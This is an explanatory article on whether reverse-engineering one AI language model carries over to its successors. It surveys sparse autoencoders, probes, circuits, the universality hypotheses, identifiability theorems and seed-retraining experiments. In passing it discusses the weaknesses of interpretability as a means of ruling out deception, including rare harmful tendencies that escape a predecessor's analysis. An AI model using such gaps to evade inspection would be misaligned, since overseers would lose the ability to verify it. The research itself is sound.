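# Does the work of reverse-engineering one frontier AI model carry over to the next?

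## What reverse-engineering a model produces, and what a new model replaces

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to explain what a neural network does by working out how it computes. They record the numbers the network produces between input and output, study them together with its weights (the parameters that training adjusts), and try to recover something like a program that a person could follow. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a long survey of the field, contrasts this with behavioural testing, in which the tester looks only at the model's inputs and outputs.

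Researchers mostly reverse-engineer one model at a time, and large models take a great deal of labour and computing. Developers replace their strongest systems, the frontier models, every few months, so the value of an analysis depends on how much of it still holds for the next model. No single figure can measure that, because an analysis produces several different kinds of result and "the next model" can mean several different things.

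### Activations, features and circuits

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a list of *d* numbers, where *d* runs to thousands in a large model. The vector then passes through a stack of layers. Each layer holds an attention module, which moves information between token positions, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which transforms the vector at each position separately. Both modules read the current vector and add their output to it. The running total is the residual stream, and in simplified form it is

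$$h_\ell(x) = h_0(x) + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell}\big(a_k(x) + m_k(x)\big),$$

where $h_0$ is the token's starting vector and $a_k$ and $m_k$ are the outputs of the attention module and the MLP in layer $k$. The values that these internal vectors take on a particular input are the model's activations. Weights stay fixed from one input to the next; activations change with every token.

A feature is a property that the model represents internally, such as the text being in French. Researchers usually model a feature as a direction in activation space, so that an activation vector is roughly a weighted sum of the directions of the features present: $h(x) \approx \sum_i \alpha_i \phi_i$, where $\alpha_i$ is the strength of feature $i$ and $\phi_i$ is its direction. Barez and colleagues treat this as a useful approximation, since researchers have also found representations that no single direction captures.

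Two simple tools follow from this picture. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to detect one property from $h$, often by comparing a weighted sum of its entries with a threshold. A steering vector is a direction that they add to $h$ to change what the model does as it runs. A probe that detects French shows that $h$ contains information identifying the language, whereas a steering vector that makes the model switch to French shows that the direction has some causal influence on the output. The model may still represent French in other places too.

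A circuit is a set of connected parts, such as features, MLPs or attention heads (the units that work in parallel inside an attention module), that together carry out a computation. The standard example is the induction circuit, in which two heads cooperate to continue a repeated pattern. One head marks each token with the token before it, and the other uses the mark to find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what came next. Some researchers start from a behaviour, assemble a dataset that elicits it, and search for the smallest set of components that reproduces the model's performance. Others start from a single prompt and trace which features led to the answer. Most of these methods explain one output token at a time, according to Barez and colleagues, and behaviour that unfolds over a long answer is still hard to trace.

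Individual neurons in language models are mostly hard to interpret, because a typical neuron responds to several unrelated things. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) offers a possible explanation called superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions by giving them nearly perpendicular directions. The paper showed this in networks small enough to understand fully. One of these had to represent five features in two dimensions. When all five were usually present, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it kept four, in two pairs pointing opposite ways, and at 90% it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon. Features stored this way interfere with each other, because one active feature looks like faint activity in its neighbours, but rare features seldom occur together,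 so the interference is small. The number of nearly perpendicular directions that fit in a space of *n* dimensions grows exponentially with *n*. Many researchers think large language models use superposition, but this is still a hypothesis.

The axes of the residual stream also have no particular meaning, which matters a good deal for reuse. Elhage and colleagues illustrate this with word embeddings, the vectors that stand for words. Multiplying every such vector by an invertible matrix $M$, and the weights that read them by $M^{-1}$, changes every coordinate but not what the model computes. Two networks with identical behaviour can therefore represent "French" by unrelated lists of numbers.

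### How a sparse autoencoder finds features

If features are directions in superposition, researchers have to find those directions. They usually do this with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small second network trained on the activations of the model under study. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) used one to extract many interpretable features from a one-layer transformer, and by mid-2024 researchers were applying the method to models with billions of parameters.

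An SAE has an encoder and a decoder. In the formulation that Barez and colleagues give, the encoder turns an activation vector $h$ into a much longer vector $z$, and the decoder tries to rebuild $h$ from it:

$$z = \sigma(W_{\text{in}}h + b_{\text{in}}), \qquad \hat{h} = W_{\text{out}}\,z.$$

Here $\sigma$ is a nonlinear function, such as one that sets negative numbers to zero, and $z$ has some multiple of *d* entries. The columns of $W_{\text{out}}$ are the dictionary. Each column is a direction in the model's activation space and a candidate feature, and the matching entry of $z$ measures how strongly that candidate is present. Training minimises the average, over a large body of text, of

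$$\|h - \hat{h}\|_2^2 + \lambda\|z\|_1.$$

The squared term penalises reconstruction error. The other term sums the absolute values of the entries of $z$, which pushes most of them to zero, and $\lambda$ sets how strongly. Penalising the number of non-zero entries would target sparsity directly, but that number does not change when the weights change slightly, so it provides no useful gradient for training. Researchers also fix each dictionary column at length one. Otherwise the SAE could lower the penalty without making $z$ sparser, by shrinking all of $z$ and lengthening the columns to compensate. The penalty also shrinks entries that should be large, and several newer SAE variants exist mainly to correct this.

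Training the SAE produces a large set of unnamed directions. Researchers, or increasingly automated pipelines, then collect the passages that activate each direction most strongly and write a description. The dictionary also depends on the value of $\lambda$, the size of $z$, and the SAE's random initialization, none of which come from the model under study. Even a dictionary that reconstructs activations well can still be misleading. In feature absorption, for example, a general feature fails to fire on some inputs because a more specific entry already includes part of its direction, so a search for the general feature misses those inputs.

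### The aim of listing every feature

Plenty of interpretability work has modest goals, such as one probe for one property. If the probe stops working on a new model, a team trains another. Reuse matters far more for an ambition that Elhage and colleagues set out in 2022, now called enumerative safety. They wanted to be confident that a model will never do certain things, such as deliberately deceive its users, and they thought identifying and enumerating *all* of its features was a promising way to get there. A complete list would let researchers say that no feature in the model does a particular thing. It would also help with dangers that nobody had thought to test for, since it would cover the whole model.

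They qualified the idea in a footnote. A model that represents the world well will have to represent deception too, if only to follow a novel, so trying to show that it has no deception feature is probably the wrong goal. A better claim would be that no deception feature takes part in certain circuits. Showing this requires finding every relevant feature and every route by which it can affect the output. Understanding the model on only one narrow kind of input would not be enough, because a safety claim has to hold on inputs unlike those that researchers studied.

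No one knows how long the list of features is. Elhage and colleagues observed that language models have information about people with very modest public profiles, including several of the paper's authors, which suggests that features may far outnumber neurons. For a very large model, they pictured a table of activations with millions of columns and billions of rows, and a dictionary perhaps a thousand times wider than the table.

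If someone did manage it, the result would be a statement about every feature of one particular network. After any change to the network, even a small one that left nearly every feature as it was, the statement would need to be checked again, because the danger might lie in a new feature.

### What an analysis leaves behind

The completeness of an analysis is the result least likely to carry over to the next model. Most other results can hold even if less stays the same between models, and it helps to consider them separately.

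| Product | What it consists of | What must hold in the new model for reuse |
|---|---|---|
| Methods and code | Programs that train SAEs, search for circuits and write labels | Researchers can read its activations, and its parts are of the same general kind |
| Dictionary weights | The matrices $W_{\text{in}}$ and $W_{\text{out}}$ for one location in one model | The same properties lie along the same directions, in a space of the same size |
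| Feature labels | A short description of each dictionary entry | The property still exists, and someone can find its new direction |
| Circuits | A map of the heads, MLPs and features behind a behaviour | The same algorithm runs, in components that correspond to the old ones |
| Claim to completeness | A statement about all features, or all features of some kind | Nothing relevant has appeared or changed anywhere |

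Like the dictionary weights, probes and steering vectors are lists of numbers that have meaning only in one model's coordinates. A label such as "text in French" can be reused for another model, but its link to a particular dictionary entry is lost when the dictionary is replaced. Circuits are also partly reusable. The general recipe of the induction circuit could still apply to a new model even if every head had moved to a different layer. A researcher who knew the recipe would have to find the heads again, but would know what to look for.

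### Four kinds of successor

How much of the work carries over depends largely on how the developer made the new model. The mildest change is further fine-tuning, in which the developer continues training the existing weights on new material, such as examples of good answers or human ratings. The new model keeps the old one's size, layers and coordinates, so the old dictionary is at least a sensible first guess. Researchers have built tools for comparing two such models, including the crosscoder, an SAE that learns one shared dictionary for both.

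A new training run of the same architecture starts from fresh random weights. The old model's feature dictionary still has the right dimensions, so it will load and run without an error even if its output is meaningless. Because the axes of the residual stream are arbitrary, the direction that represents French in the old network is not guaranteed to mean anything in the new one.

If the new model has a larger *d*, the old directions have too few entries to be added to its activations. The new model may also represent properties that the smaller one had to drop for lack of dimensions, as the two-dimensional toy network dropped three of its five features.

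A new architecture changes the model's components. Barez and colleagues mention several departures from the classic transformer in open models. Llama 3 uses grouped-query attention, while DeepSeek-V3 uses multi-head latent attention and a mixture of experts, in which only some blocks of neurons run on any given token. A circuit diagram drawn for classic MLPs may have no obvious counterpart in a mixture-of-experts model. Superposition could also differ. Elhage and colleagues expected mixture-of-experts models to have less of it because such models can have more neurons for the same amount of computation.

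A release can combine several of these changes, often with newer training data, and the version number doesn't indicate which ones. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, publishes a table of models with release dates and scores, but the table has no column for whether a model was developed from an older network or trained from scratch.

### The pace of replacement

The same table feeds the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one score. OpenAI's GPT-4 led that index for roughly a year after March 2023, and the next-longest lead, held by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (July 2026). The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports Epoch's finding that the lead has changed hands 17 times since Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4 in February 2024, with a median stay at the top of about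 seven weeks.

Seven weeks is a number for the whole industry, and it somewhat overstates the problem for an interpretability team. A model that loses the lead to a rival does not vanish, and its developer may go on selling it for months. Teams inside a laboratory work to that laboratory's own schedule. Here are the dates that Epoch AI gives for Anthropic's largest models, with the gaps worked out from them:

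| Model | Release date | Days since the previous one |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 22 May 2025 | – |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 5 August 2025 | 75 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 24 November 2025 | 111 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5 February 2026 | 73 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 16 April 2026 | 70 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 28 May 2026 | 42 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9 June 2026 | 12 |

The last gap probably should not count for much, since Fable 5 has a different name and may not be a replacement for Opus 4.8. Within the Opus line, the typical interval is about ten weeks. OpenAI went from GPT-5 in August 2025 to GPT-5.5 in April 2026 with four releases in between, an average of about seven and a half weeks between releases. So a team that needs half a year to analyse one model will finish two or three versions behind.

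The Decoder also notes that new leaders now appear more often and improve less on the previous one. An index of benchmark scores cannot show whether smaller gains in capability come with smaller changes inside the network, a pattern that would be encouraging for reuse.

### Strong and weak universality

The optimistic hypothesis, called universality, is that separately trained networks end up alike inside, which would make it matter less that developers keep replacing them. It has a weak and a strong version. Barez and colleagues define weak universality as convergence in the algorithms or recurring patterns of computation, which different models may encode in different internal representations. Under strong universality, the representations themselves converge towards a shared form. Two models that both contain an induction circuit, in different layers and along unrelated directions, would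 satisfy the weak version. The strong version would also require their features to stand in the same geometric relation to one another. Taken most literally, this means a single change of coordinates would line up one model's dictionary with the other's.

If the strong version holds, a team could estimate that change of coordinates once and reuse most of its old work, including the dictionary, the labels and probably a good part of the circuits. If only the weak version holds, the methods and a useful list of things to look for carry over, but the team has to retrain the dictionary and find each labelled feature again. Barez and colleagues conclude that, in the weak case, even a complete mechanistic understanding of one model may fail to generalise to others. They read the evidence of recurring features, attention patterns and circuits across models and scales as support for weak universality.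 The case for the strong version rests mostly on metrics of overall similarity between representations, and recent studies have found those results fragile. Differences in architecture, data or the course of training can all make representations differ.

Part of the disagreement comes from different definitions of "feature". Elhage and colleagues worked with a definition of a feature as a property of the input that any sufficiently large network will reliably devote a neuron to. Curve detectors qualify because they turn up across vision models above a certain size. This makes some carry-over true almost by definition, because anything that does not recur in larger networks does not count as a feature. Barez and colleagues instead define a feature as a geometric structure in one model's activation space that predicts and influences the expression of a concept. Under their definition, two models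 can share a concept without sharing the feature, so whether anything carries over has to be tested by experiment.

Neither version of universality is enough by itself to support the claim to completeness. A team might find all its old features in the new model, correctly matched and labelled, and still not know how many new ones there are.

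## Theory: when two models can be expected to work the same way inside

Training selects a network for its outputs, and many different sets of weights give the same outputs. How much of an old analysis could apply to a new model therefore depends partly on how far a model's behaviour determines what happens inside it. A researcher can undo some of the internal differences between networks with the same outputs using a single matrix. The remaining differences are harder to characterize, and existing theorems cover only some of them.

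### Rotating the residual stream

The change of coordinates that Elhage and colleagues described for word embeddings also works on the whole residual stream. Suppose someone takes a trained model and chooses a rotation $R$, a matrix that turns vectors without changing their lengths or the angles between them, so that $R^\top R = I$. They then change every matrix that writes to the stream and every matrix that reads from it as follows:

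$$W_{\text{write}} \to R\,W_{\text{write}}, \qquad W_{\text{read}} \to W_{\text{read}}R^\top.$$

Every activation $h$ becomes $Rh$. A module that used to receive $W_{\text{read}}h$ now receives $W_{\text{read}}R^\top R h$, which equals $W_{\text{read}}h$. The edited model gives the same output as the original on every input, but all of its internal directions have moved.

Two dimensions are enough to show what this does to a probe. In model A, French lies at $(1,0)$ and formal writing at $(0,1)$. Model B is model A after a quarter turn anticlockwise,

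$$R = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & -1 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix},$$

so French now lies at $(0,1)$ and formality at $(-1,0)$. A's French probe has weights $(1,0)$, and multiplying it by $R$ gives $(0,1)$. Here are the readings on three texts, with French at strength 3 and formality at strength 2 wherever they occur:

| Text | Activation in A | Activation in B | A's probe on A | A's probe on B | Rotated probe on B |
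|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Informal French | (3, 0) | (0, 3) | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Formal English | (0, 2) | (−2, 0) | 0 | −2 | 0 |
| Formal French | (3, 2) | (−2, 3) | 3 | −2 | 3 |

The old probe misses French in B entirely, and on formal texts it measures formality with the wrong sign. Likewise, using $(1,0)$ as a steering vector in B to get French would make the writing less formal. In a large model, the failure would usually look more like noise, because a random rotation in $d$ dimensions leaves a direction almost perpendicular to where it started, with a typical cosine of about $1/\sqrt{d}$, or 1/64 when $d$ is 4,096.

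To find the rotation $R$, a researcher runs both models on the same texts and minimises $\sum_x \|R\,h_A(x) - h_B(x)\|^2$. This is the orthogonal Procrustes problem, which standard linear algebra libraries can solve exactly. The fit needs roughly as many independent activations as there are dimensions. Each token supplies one, so a modest amount of text is enough.

A sparse autoencoder can also be carried over to the second model. If its encoder becomes $W_{\text{in}}R^\top$ and its decoder $R\,W_{\text{out}}$, the code $z$, the reconstruction error and the sparsity penalty do not change. This works only if the two models differ by a rotation, which is a strong assumption. However, *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (McCann, 2026) reports something very close to it for small transformers trained from different random starts.

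### What normalisation does to the symmetry

Without normalisation, any invertible matrix could replace $R$ above, including one that stretches some directions and shrinks others. Real transformers rescale the residual stream before each module reads it, which rules out most of those matrices. One common form, RMSNorm, divides the vector by the root mean square of its entries and then multiplies each entry by a learned gain. A rotation preserves length, so it doesn't change the divisor. The gains depend on the choice of axes because each acts on one coordinate, but they can be multiplied into the weight matrices that read the result. McCann counts rotation of the residual stream as an exact symmetry only if this is done.

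LayerNorm, another common form, also subtracts the average of the entries, which removes the part of the vector along $(1,1,\dots,1)$. With the gains folded in, the symmetry is therefore exact only for rotations that leave this axis in place. This restriction is tiny because the vector has thousands of dimensions.

There is less freedom elsewhere in the network. An MLP applies its nonlinear function to each neuron separately, so rotating the neurons would change the computation. But shuffling the neurons within a layer, or the attention heads, would not affect any output. A finding about "head 3 in layer 5" therefore can't be carried over to a retrained model by its label, any more than a list of coordinates can.

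### When equal outputs force matching representations

Because of symmetry, two models with identical behaviour can differ internally by a rotation. They might also differ in ways that no linear map could undo. Identifiability theory, which began in statistics, studies what an output distribution determines about the model that produced it.

Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, proved a result for models that compute the probability of an output $y$ given an input $x$ as

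$$p(y\mid x) = \frac{\exp\big(f(x)\cdot g(y)\big)}{\sum_{y'}\exp\big(f(x)\cdot g(y')\big)}.$$

In a language model, $f(x)$ is the vector at the last layer after the model has read the text $x$, and $g(y)$ is a learned vector for the candidate next token $y$. Suppose a second model, with functions $f'$ and $g'$, gives every token the same probability after every text. Take two tokens $a$ and $b$ and divide their probabilities. The denominators cancel, and taking logarithms leaves

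$$\big(g(a)-g(b)\big)\cdot f(x) = \big(g'(a)-g'(b)\big)\cdot f'(x).$$

Now do this for $d$ different pairs of tokens, and collect the difference vectors as the columns of two matrices, $L$ and $L'$. Then $L^\top f(x) = L'^\top f'(x)$, and if $L'$ is invertible,

$$f'(x) = (L'^\top)^{-1}L^\top f(x) = A f(x).$$

The matrix $A$ does not depend on $x$, so the same linear map relates the two models' representations of all text. The proof requires $d$ token pairs whose difference vectors are linearly independent, which Roeder and colleagues call the diversity condition. This takes at least $d+1$ tokens, and a language model usually has tens of thousands, so the condition is easy to meet.

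Every linear probe on one model's last layer then has an exact counterpart on the other's. But $A$ can be any invertible matrix, so it may stretch the space as well as rotate it. The angles between features can therefore differ between the two models, and a dictionary that gives the best balance between error and sparsity in one may not do so in the other.

The theorem also assumes that both models have the same width. *All or None* (Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues, 2024) drops both this assumption and the diversity condition. Part of a representation may never affect a prediction. If $f(x)$ has three dimensions but the differences between token vectors all lie in a plane, the component of $f(x)$ perpendicular to that plane doesn't affect any probability, and the network can store anything there. The paper proves that two models have the same next-token distribution if and only if the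 parts that do affect predictions are related by an invertible linear map. Those parts must have the same number of dimensions, even if one model is wider than the other.

Suppose a linear probe on $f(x)$ recovers how a model would answer "Is the text written in English?" after reading $x$. If the relevant directions lie in the part of $f(x)$ that affects predictions, such a probe exists either for every model with the same output distribution or for none of them. A property in the unused part need not carry over, because an equivalent model can distort that part arbitrarily.

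Real models seem to be more regular than the theorem requires. When researchers plot representations along their main axes of variation, they often find parallel structure, such as the step from "easy" to "easiest" running parallel to the step from "lucky" to "luckiest". According to Marconato and colleagues, large distortions in the unused part would have hidden this. They suggest that the widths developers choose may happen to satisfy the diversity condition, or that the architecture and training algorithm favour a subset of the equivalent solutions. Either explanation would make reuse more plausible, but neither has been proven.

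### Why nearly equal outputs are not enough

All of this requires the two models to have identical output distributions, and a successor with identical outputs would not be worth releasing. Marconato and colleagues argue that any two models with enough capacity would become equivalent if both were trained to the optimum on the same data. They also give reasons to doubt that this happens. A model's width limits what it can express, and models of this form give every possible text some probability, even though many texts never occur. Their theorem also assumes that the models share a token vocabulary, and its extension to partly overlapping vocabularies is a conjecture.

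Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) proved in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* that two models can have similar outputs without having similar representations. They measured the difference in outputs with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of $\log(p/p')$ over the outputs that the first model produces. For any KL divergence above zero, however small, they could construct two models whose last-layer vectors are far from linearly related.

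The construction arranges the output vectors $g(y)$ around the origin, all with the same length, and places each input's vector closest to the correct label's vector. The second model uses the same arrangement with the labels shuffled, so that different labels are neighbours. As the output vectors get longer, both models become nearly certain of the right answer, so differences in how they rank the wrong answers matter less. In a numerical example, lengthening the vectors from 3 to 18 reduced the KL divergence between the models' outputs from 0.89 to 0.0001. The correlation between their representations after the best linear alignment (1 would be a perfect match) never rose above 0.001.

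The proof by Roeder and colleagues uses the ratio between the probabilities of any two tokens, however unlikely both are. KL divergence weights each token by its probability, so it barely changes if one model gives a token a chance of one in a billion and another gives it one in a trillion. Few next tokens are plausible at any point in a text, so two models can differ on many of these ratios and still have a small KL divergence.

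Nielsen and colleagues also looked for the effect in trained networks. They trained image classifiers several times on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, with a last layer only two dimensions wide. Trucks clustered between automobiles and ships in one run, and between automobiles and horses in another. The two networks had almost the same test loss (1.19 and 1.18), but their correlation after alignment was only 0.55. This is fairly weak evidence about large models, because squeezing ten classes into two dimensions forces arbitrary choices about which classes sit next to each other. The KL divergence between the two networks was also about 1.1, so their outputs were not really close.

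The same paper has a more hopeful theorem. If two models are within $\epsilon$ of each other on a stricter distance, which compares log-probabilities across nearly all labels, then the dissimilarity of their representations is at most $2d\epsilon$, where $d$ is the width of the representations. Dissimilarity can't exceed 1, so the bound is only informative when $\epsilon$ is below $1/(2d)$, or about 0.0001 for a model 4,096 wide. Even the CIFAR-10 networks were not close enough for it to apply. In small synthetic tasks, networks 256 units wide were closer to each other in both outputs and representations than networks 16 units wide were. Roeder and colleagues had found a similar trend with network size and the amount of training data.

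These theorems cover only the last layer, while researchers usually look for features and circuits in the middle of the network. This is perhaps the theorems' most serious limit for interpretability. A single linear step separates the last layer from the output, so the output constrains it tightly. Earlier layers feed into further nonlinear computation, which could turn many different encodings into the same output. Nielsen and colleagues describe identifiability for intermediate layers as an open problem. When Roeder and colleagues compared four sizes of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, on about 2,000 sentences, the models' last layers were much more closely related than three earlier layers were.

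### Several circuits for one behaviour

Even one network may not have a single correct circuit explanation. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained MLPs so small that they could list every possible circuit. One had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. They found 85 circuits in it that each reproduced the behaviour perfectly. Each circuit had an average of 535.8 valid interpretations as a sequence of logic gates.

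They also worked in the opposite direction, starting with a candidate algorithm and looking for a place in the network that implements it. A place counted as a match only if changing the network's internal values there had the same effect as changing the corresponding variables in the algorithm. They tried two algorithms for XOR and found perfect matches for both, in 159 locations altogether.

A team studying a new model would probably work this way, since it already knows the old model's algorithm and only has to look for it in the new one. The XOR result suggests finding it is weaker evidence than it seems, and that the team should test rival algorithms as well. It also means two teams could report different circuits for the old and new models even if nothing relevant had changed.

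It is unclear how far this applies to language models. When Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. When they trained one network on several logic gates at once, the number of explanations for each gate fell as the number of gates rose from one to four. Frontier models are far larger than these networks and learn far more tasks, so the first trend would give them more interpretations and the second fewer. The one larger network tested distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, and its last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

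Méloux and colleagues point out that an explanation need not be unique to be useful. It may be enough that it lets people predict and control what the model does. This standard suits a team that only needs a working monitor, but it is less helpful for arguing that the model has no other route to a behaviour.

### The Platonic representation hypothesis

The drop in explanations as tasks were added illustrates a much broader conjecture on a small scale. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) propose that neural networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, even when trained on different data or for different objectives. The name refers to Plato's cave. In this analogy, training data are the shadows on the wall, and the networks gradually recover the objects that cast them.

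*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* compares how two models arrange a set of inputs, using the inner products $f(x_i)\cdot f(x_j)$ between representations within each model, which no rotation changes. It finds each input's nearest neighbours in both models and counts how many the two lists share. Among 78 vision models, those that did well on a broad set of other tasks were more alike than those that did poorly. For Wikipedia images and their captions, the similarities between captions in better language models more closely matched the similarities between images in vision models.

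Huh and colleagues give three reasons to expect models' representations to converge as the models scale up. Each additional task rules out some representations, so fewer can handle a hundred tasks than ten. Larger networks can express more functions, so if there is a best representation, two large networks are more likely to reach it than two small ones, which may settle on different approximations. They also argue that deep networks tend towards simple solutions, and that this tendency strengthens as networks grow.

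These arguments support reuse between two very strong models more than between a model and its stronger replacement. The weaker vision models differed a good deal from one another, and an older model may be weak by the new one's standards. New tasks also add constraints that the old representation never had to satisfy. Huh and colleagues acknowledge another limit, that different sources of data carry different information. For example, touch can convey an object's shape but not its colour.

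Later papers dispute how much models converge. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) reports that the trend linking performance to similarity appears only with the nearest-neighbour measure, and that researchers don't agree on what the models are converging to. The choice of measure matters a lot for reuse, because agreement about neighbours does not guarantee that a probe or dictionary will transfer. In the CIFAR-10 example, a truck's nearest neighbours would mostly be other trucks in both networks, yet no linear map would line up the clusters.

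Gröger and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, challenge the measurements of alignment between models. According to *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026), they argue that some of the apparent alignment may come from a growing number of chance correlations. The latter paper adds a philosophical objection called the disjunction problem. If an internal state responds to horses and also, on dark nights, to cows, correlations alone cannot settle whether it represents "horse" or "horse or badly lit cow". A feature label that fits two models equally well on ordinary text could therefore still be wrong for one of them on unusual inputs.

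*A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity* (2026) states the hypothesis as convergence to the same representation "up to some transform". If that transform could be any nonlinear function, a team could reuse little of its work on one model for the next, even if the hypothesis were true.

### Which results should survive

Methods are the most likely to carry over, since training a sparse autoencoder (SAE) on rotated activations is the same problem as training it on the originals. Probes, steering vectors and dictionary weights should fail on a separately trained model until someone aligns the two models' activations, and experiments are needed to tell whether alignment is enough in the middle layers. A fine-tuned successor starts with the old model's directions, but no theorem limits how far further training can move them.

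A linear map from a narrower model into a wider one cannot reach all of the new space, however it is fitted. From 4,096 dimensions into 8,192, it reaches at most half of them. Feature labels do not have this limit. They should carry over best for properties that strongly affect what both models predict, such as the language of a text, because the identifiability theorems cover those properties. A circuit found in one model should carry over only as an algorithm to look for in the next.

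None of these results supports assuming that a complete account of one model would also be complete for its successor. Similar behaviour least constrains the parts of a representation that rarely affect the output. A harmful tendency that appears once in a million conversations adds almost nothing to the KL divergence between two models, so a successor could closely match its predecessor on ordinary text and still represent that tendency differently, or have it when the older model did not.

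## Experiments that retrain the same model from a different random start

In theory, two networks can behave alike but work differently inside. To find out how much trained networks differ, researchers train one design several times on the same data and change only the random seed, which sets the initial weights and often the order of the training data. No developer would release one of these models as a successor, because it would be no better than the original, but comparing them is about the easiest test of whether findings carry over. A finding that doesn't hold for a new seed is unlikely to hold when the size, data and architecture change too.

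### Networks that learn group operations

In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) trained small networks of different designs to take two elements of a mathematical group and output their combination, a task simple enough to understand completely. A group is a set of elements with a rule for combining any two of them, such as the hours on a clock under addition.

They worked out an algorithm that solves this task for any finite group, then examined the networks' weights and outputs and found that the networks consistently learn it. The algorithm assigns a matrix to each element so that multiplying two matrices gives the same answer as combining the two elements. On a twelve-hour clock, for example, the matrix for hour $a$ can be a rotation by $30a$ degrees. Turning by $30a$ and then by $30b$ degrees is the same as turning by $30(a+b)$, so the network can get the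 answer from the final angle. Rotations by $150a$ degrees work just as well, since the twelve hours still get twelve different angles. Nothing in the task favors one set of rotations over the other.

Chughtai and colleagues could describe the whole family of circuits and features that networks learn when trained on group composition, but which of these a particular network learned, and in what order, was arbitrary. They called this mixed evidence for universality. It fits the weak version of that hypothesis, in which networks share underlying principles but differ in the specific circuits they learn.

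A researcher who had reverse-engineered one of these networks would know every option available to the next one and only need to check which it had learned. That depends on having a complete list of the options, which a well-developed branch of mathematics provides here but nobody has for language.

### Matching neurons

In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) looked for matches between single neurons in five copies of GPT-2 trained from different seeds. They kept the design and data identical to get a rough upper limit on the similarity to expect after larger changes.

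They ran 100 million tokens of text through the models. For each neuron $i$ in the first copy, they computed the correlation $\rho_{i,j}$ between its activity and that of every neuron $j$ in another copy, and kept the highest. With tens of thousands of candidates, some neuron will correlate fairly well by chance, so they repeated the search after randomly mixing the neurons in each layer of the other copy. The score for neuron $i$ is the difference, averaged over the set $M$ of four other copies:

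$$\varrho_i = \frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{m\in M}\Big(\max_j \rho^{m}_{i,j} - \max_j \bar\rho^{\,m}_{i,j}\Big),$$

where $\bar\rho$ is the correlation with the mixed neurons. They counted a neuron as universal if its score exceeded 0.5, a threshold they admitted was somewhat arbitrary.

About 1.3% of neurons (1,253 of 98,304) passed in GPT-2 medium, compared with 4.16% in GPT-2 small and 1.26% in Pythia-160M, an open research model from the non-profit EleutherAI. A neuron that matched well in one copy usually matched about as well in the others, so the same small group of neurons tended to match each time.

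Those neurons were unusually easy to interpret. Most were inactive on nearly all text but strongly active on one kind. One responded to medical writing, another to a comma in the previous position, and a third made the model less likely to predict numbers between 1700 and 2050. A later study of five GPT-2 models, *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025), followed such neurons through training. They appeared early, and over 80% were still universal at later stages. Disabling them raised the models' prediction error significantly.

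The match rate of 1–5% probably understates what the copies have in common. If networks store features in superposition, one copy may spread a feature over thirty neurons and another over a different forty, so no single pair of neurons would correlate well. Still, the low rate means that a catalogue of what each neuron does in one model would be almost useless for a retrained copy, even after matching the neurons as well as possible.

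### Matching attention heads

Most published circuits in language models are lists of attention heads, so the stability of heads matters more directly for circuits. Each head produces a table of how much each token attends to each earlier token. Its rows and columns are positions in the text, which are the same for every model, so researchers can compare heads across models without first aligning the models' internal coordinates.

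Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, retrained 26 model configurations from different random starts. They trained each configuration with two, four or eight layers 50 times, and each twelve-layer configuration, a replica of GPT-2 small, five times. For each attention head in one copy, they found the head in the same layer of each other copy whose attention scores were most similar over a set of prompts. They then averaged these similarities, measured as cosines with 1 for identical patterns, over all the other copies.

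In a model with eight layers of eight heads, average stability was 1.0 in the first layer, fell to about 0.70 in the fifth and rose again towards the end. Letting a head match heads in any layer raised these averages only slightly, and deeper models had a larger dip in the middle layers. Longer prompts also lowered stability sharply, although the longest tested had only 50 tokens.

An average cosine of 0.70 does not mean that 70% of the heads match. Attention scores are never negative, so even unrelated heads have a positive cosine, and taking the best of eight candidates raises it further. The early layers may also look more stable than they are. Bali and colleagues found that heads in the early and late layers tend to resemble their neighbours, which gives each of them several plausible matches, whereas heads in the middle layers are more distinctive.

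In the deeper layers, the unstable heads mattered more to the model's function than the stable heads beside them. A circuit diagram that includes these unstable heads will therefore probably need redoing for a retrained copy.

Switching to an optimizer with weight decay, which steadily shrinks the weights during training, made heads substantially more stable. Bali and colleagues note that training choices like this may barely change a model's performance. A developer could perhaps make interpretability work last longer with little loss of performance, though no one has tried this with a large model.

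Models trained from different seeds look more alike when compared at a coarser scale. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) maps tokens by how strongly the model's components respond to them, and its maps for four seeds have very similar overall shapes. A fin-shaped cluster of spacing tokens is present in all four but develops differently in some of them. Bali and colleagues found that the residual stream is much more stable across seeds than the individual heads that write to it.

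### Matching activations after a rotation

If the residual stream is the stable part, a dictionary or probe that reads it should carry over to a retrained copy once someone corrects for the change of coordinates. McCann tested this on a two-layer transformer with 104,448 parameters that tracks how deeply brackets are nested and whether they close correctly. McCann also tested it on Pythia-70m, a 71-million-parameter model trained on ordinary text, for which EleutherAI has published nine training runs from different seeds.

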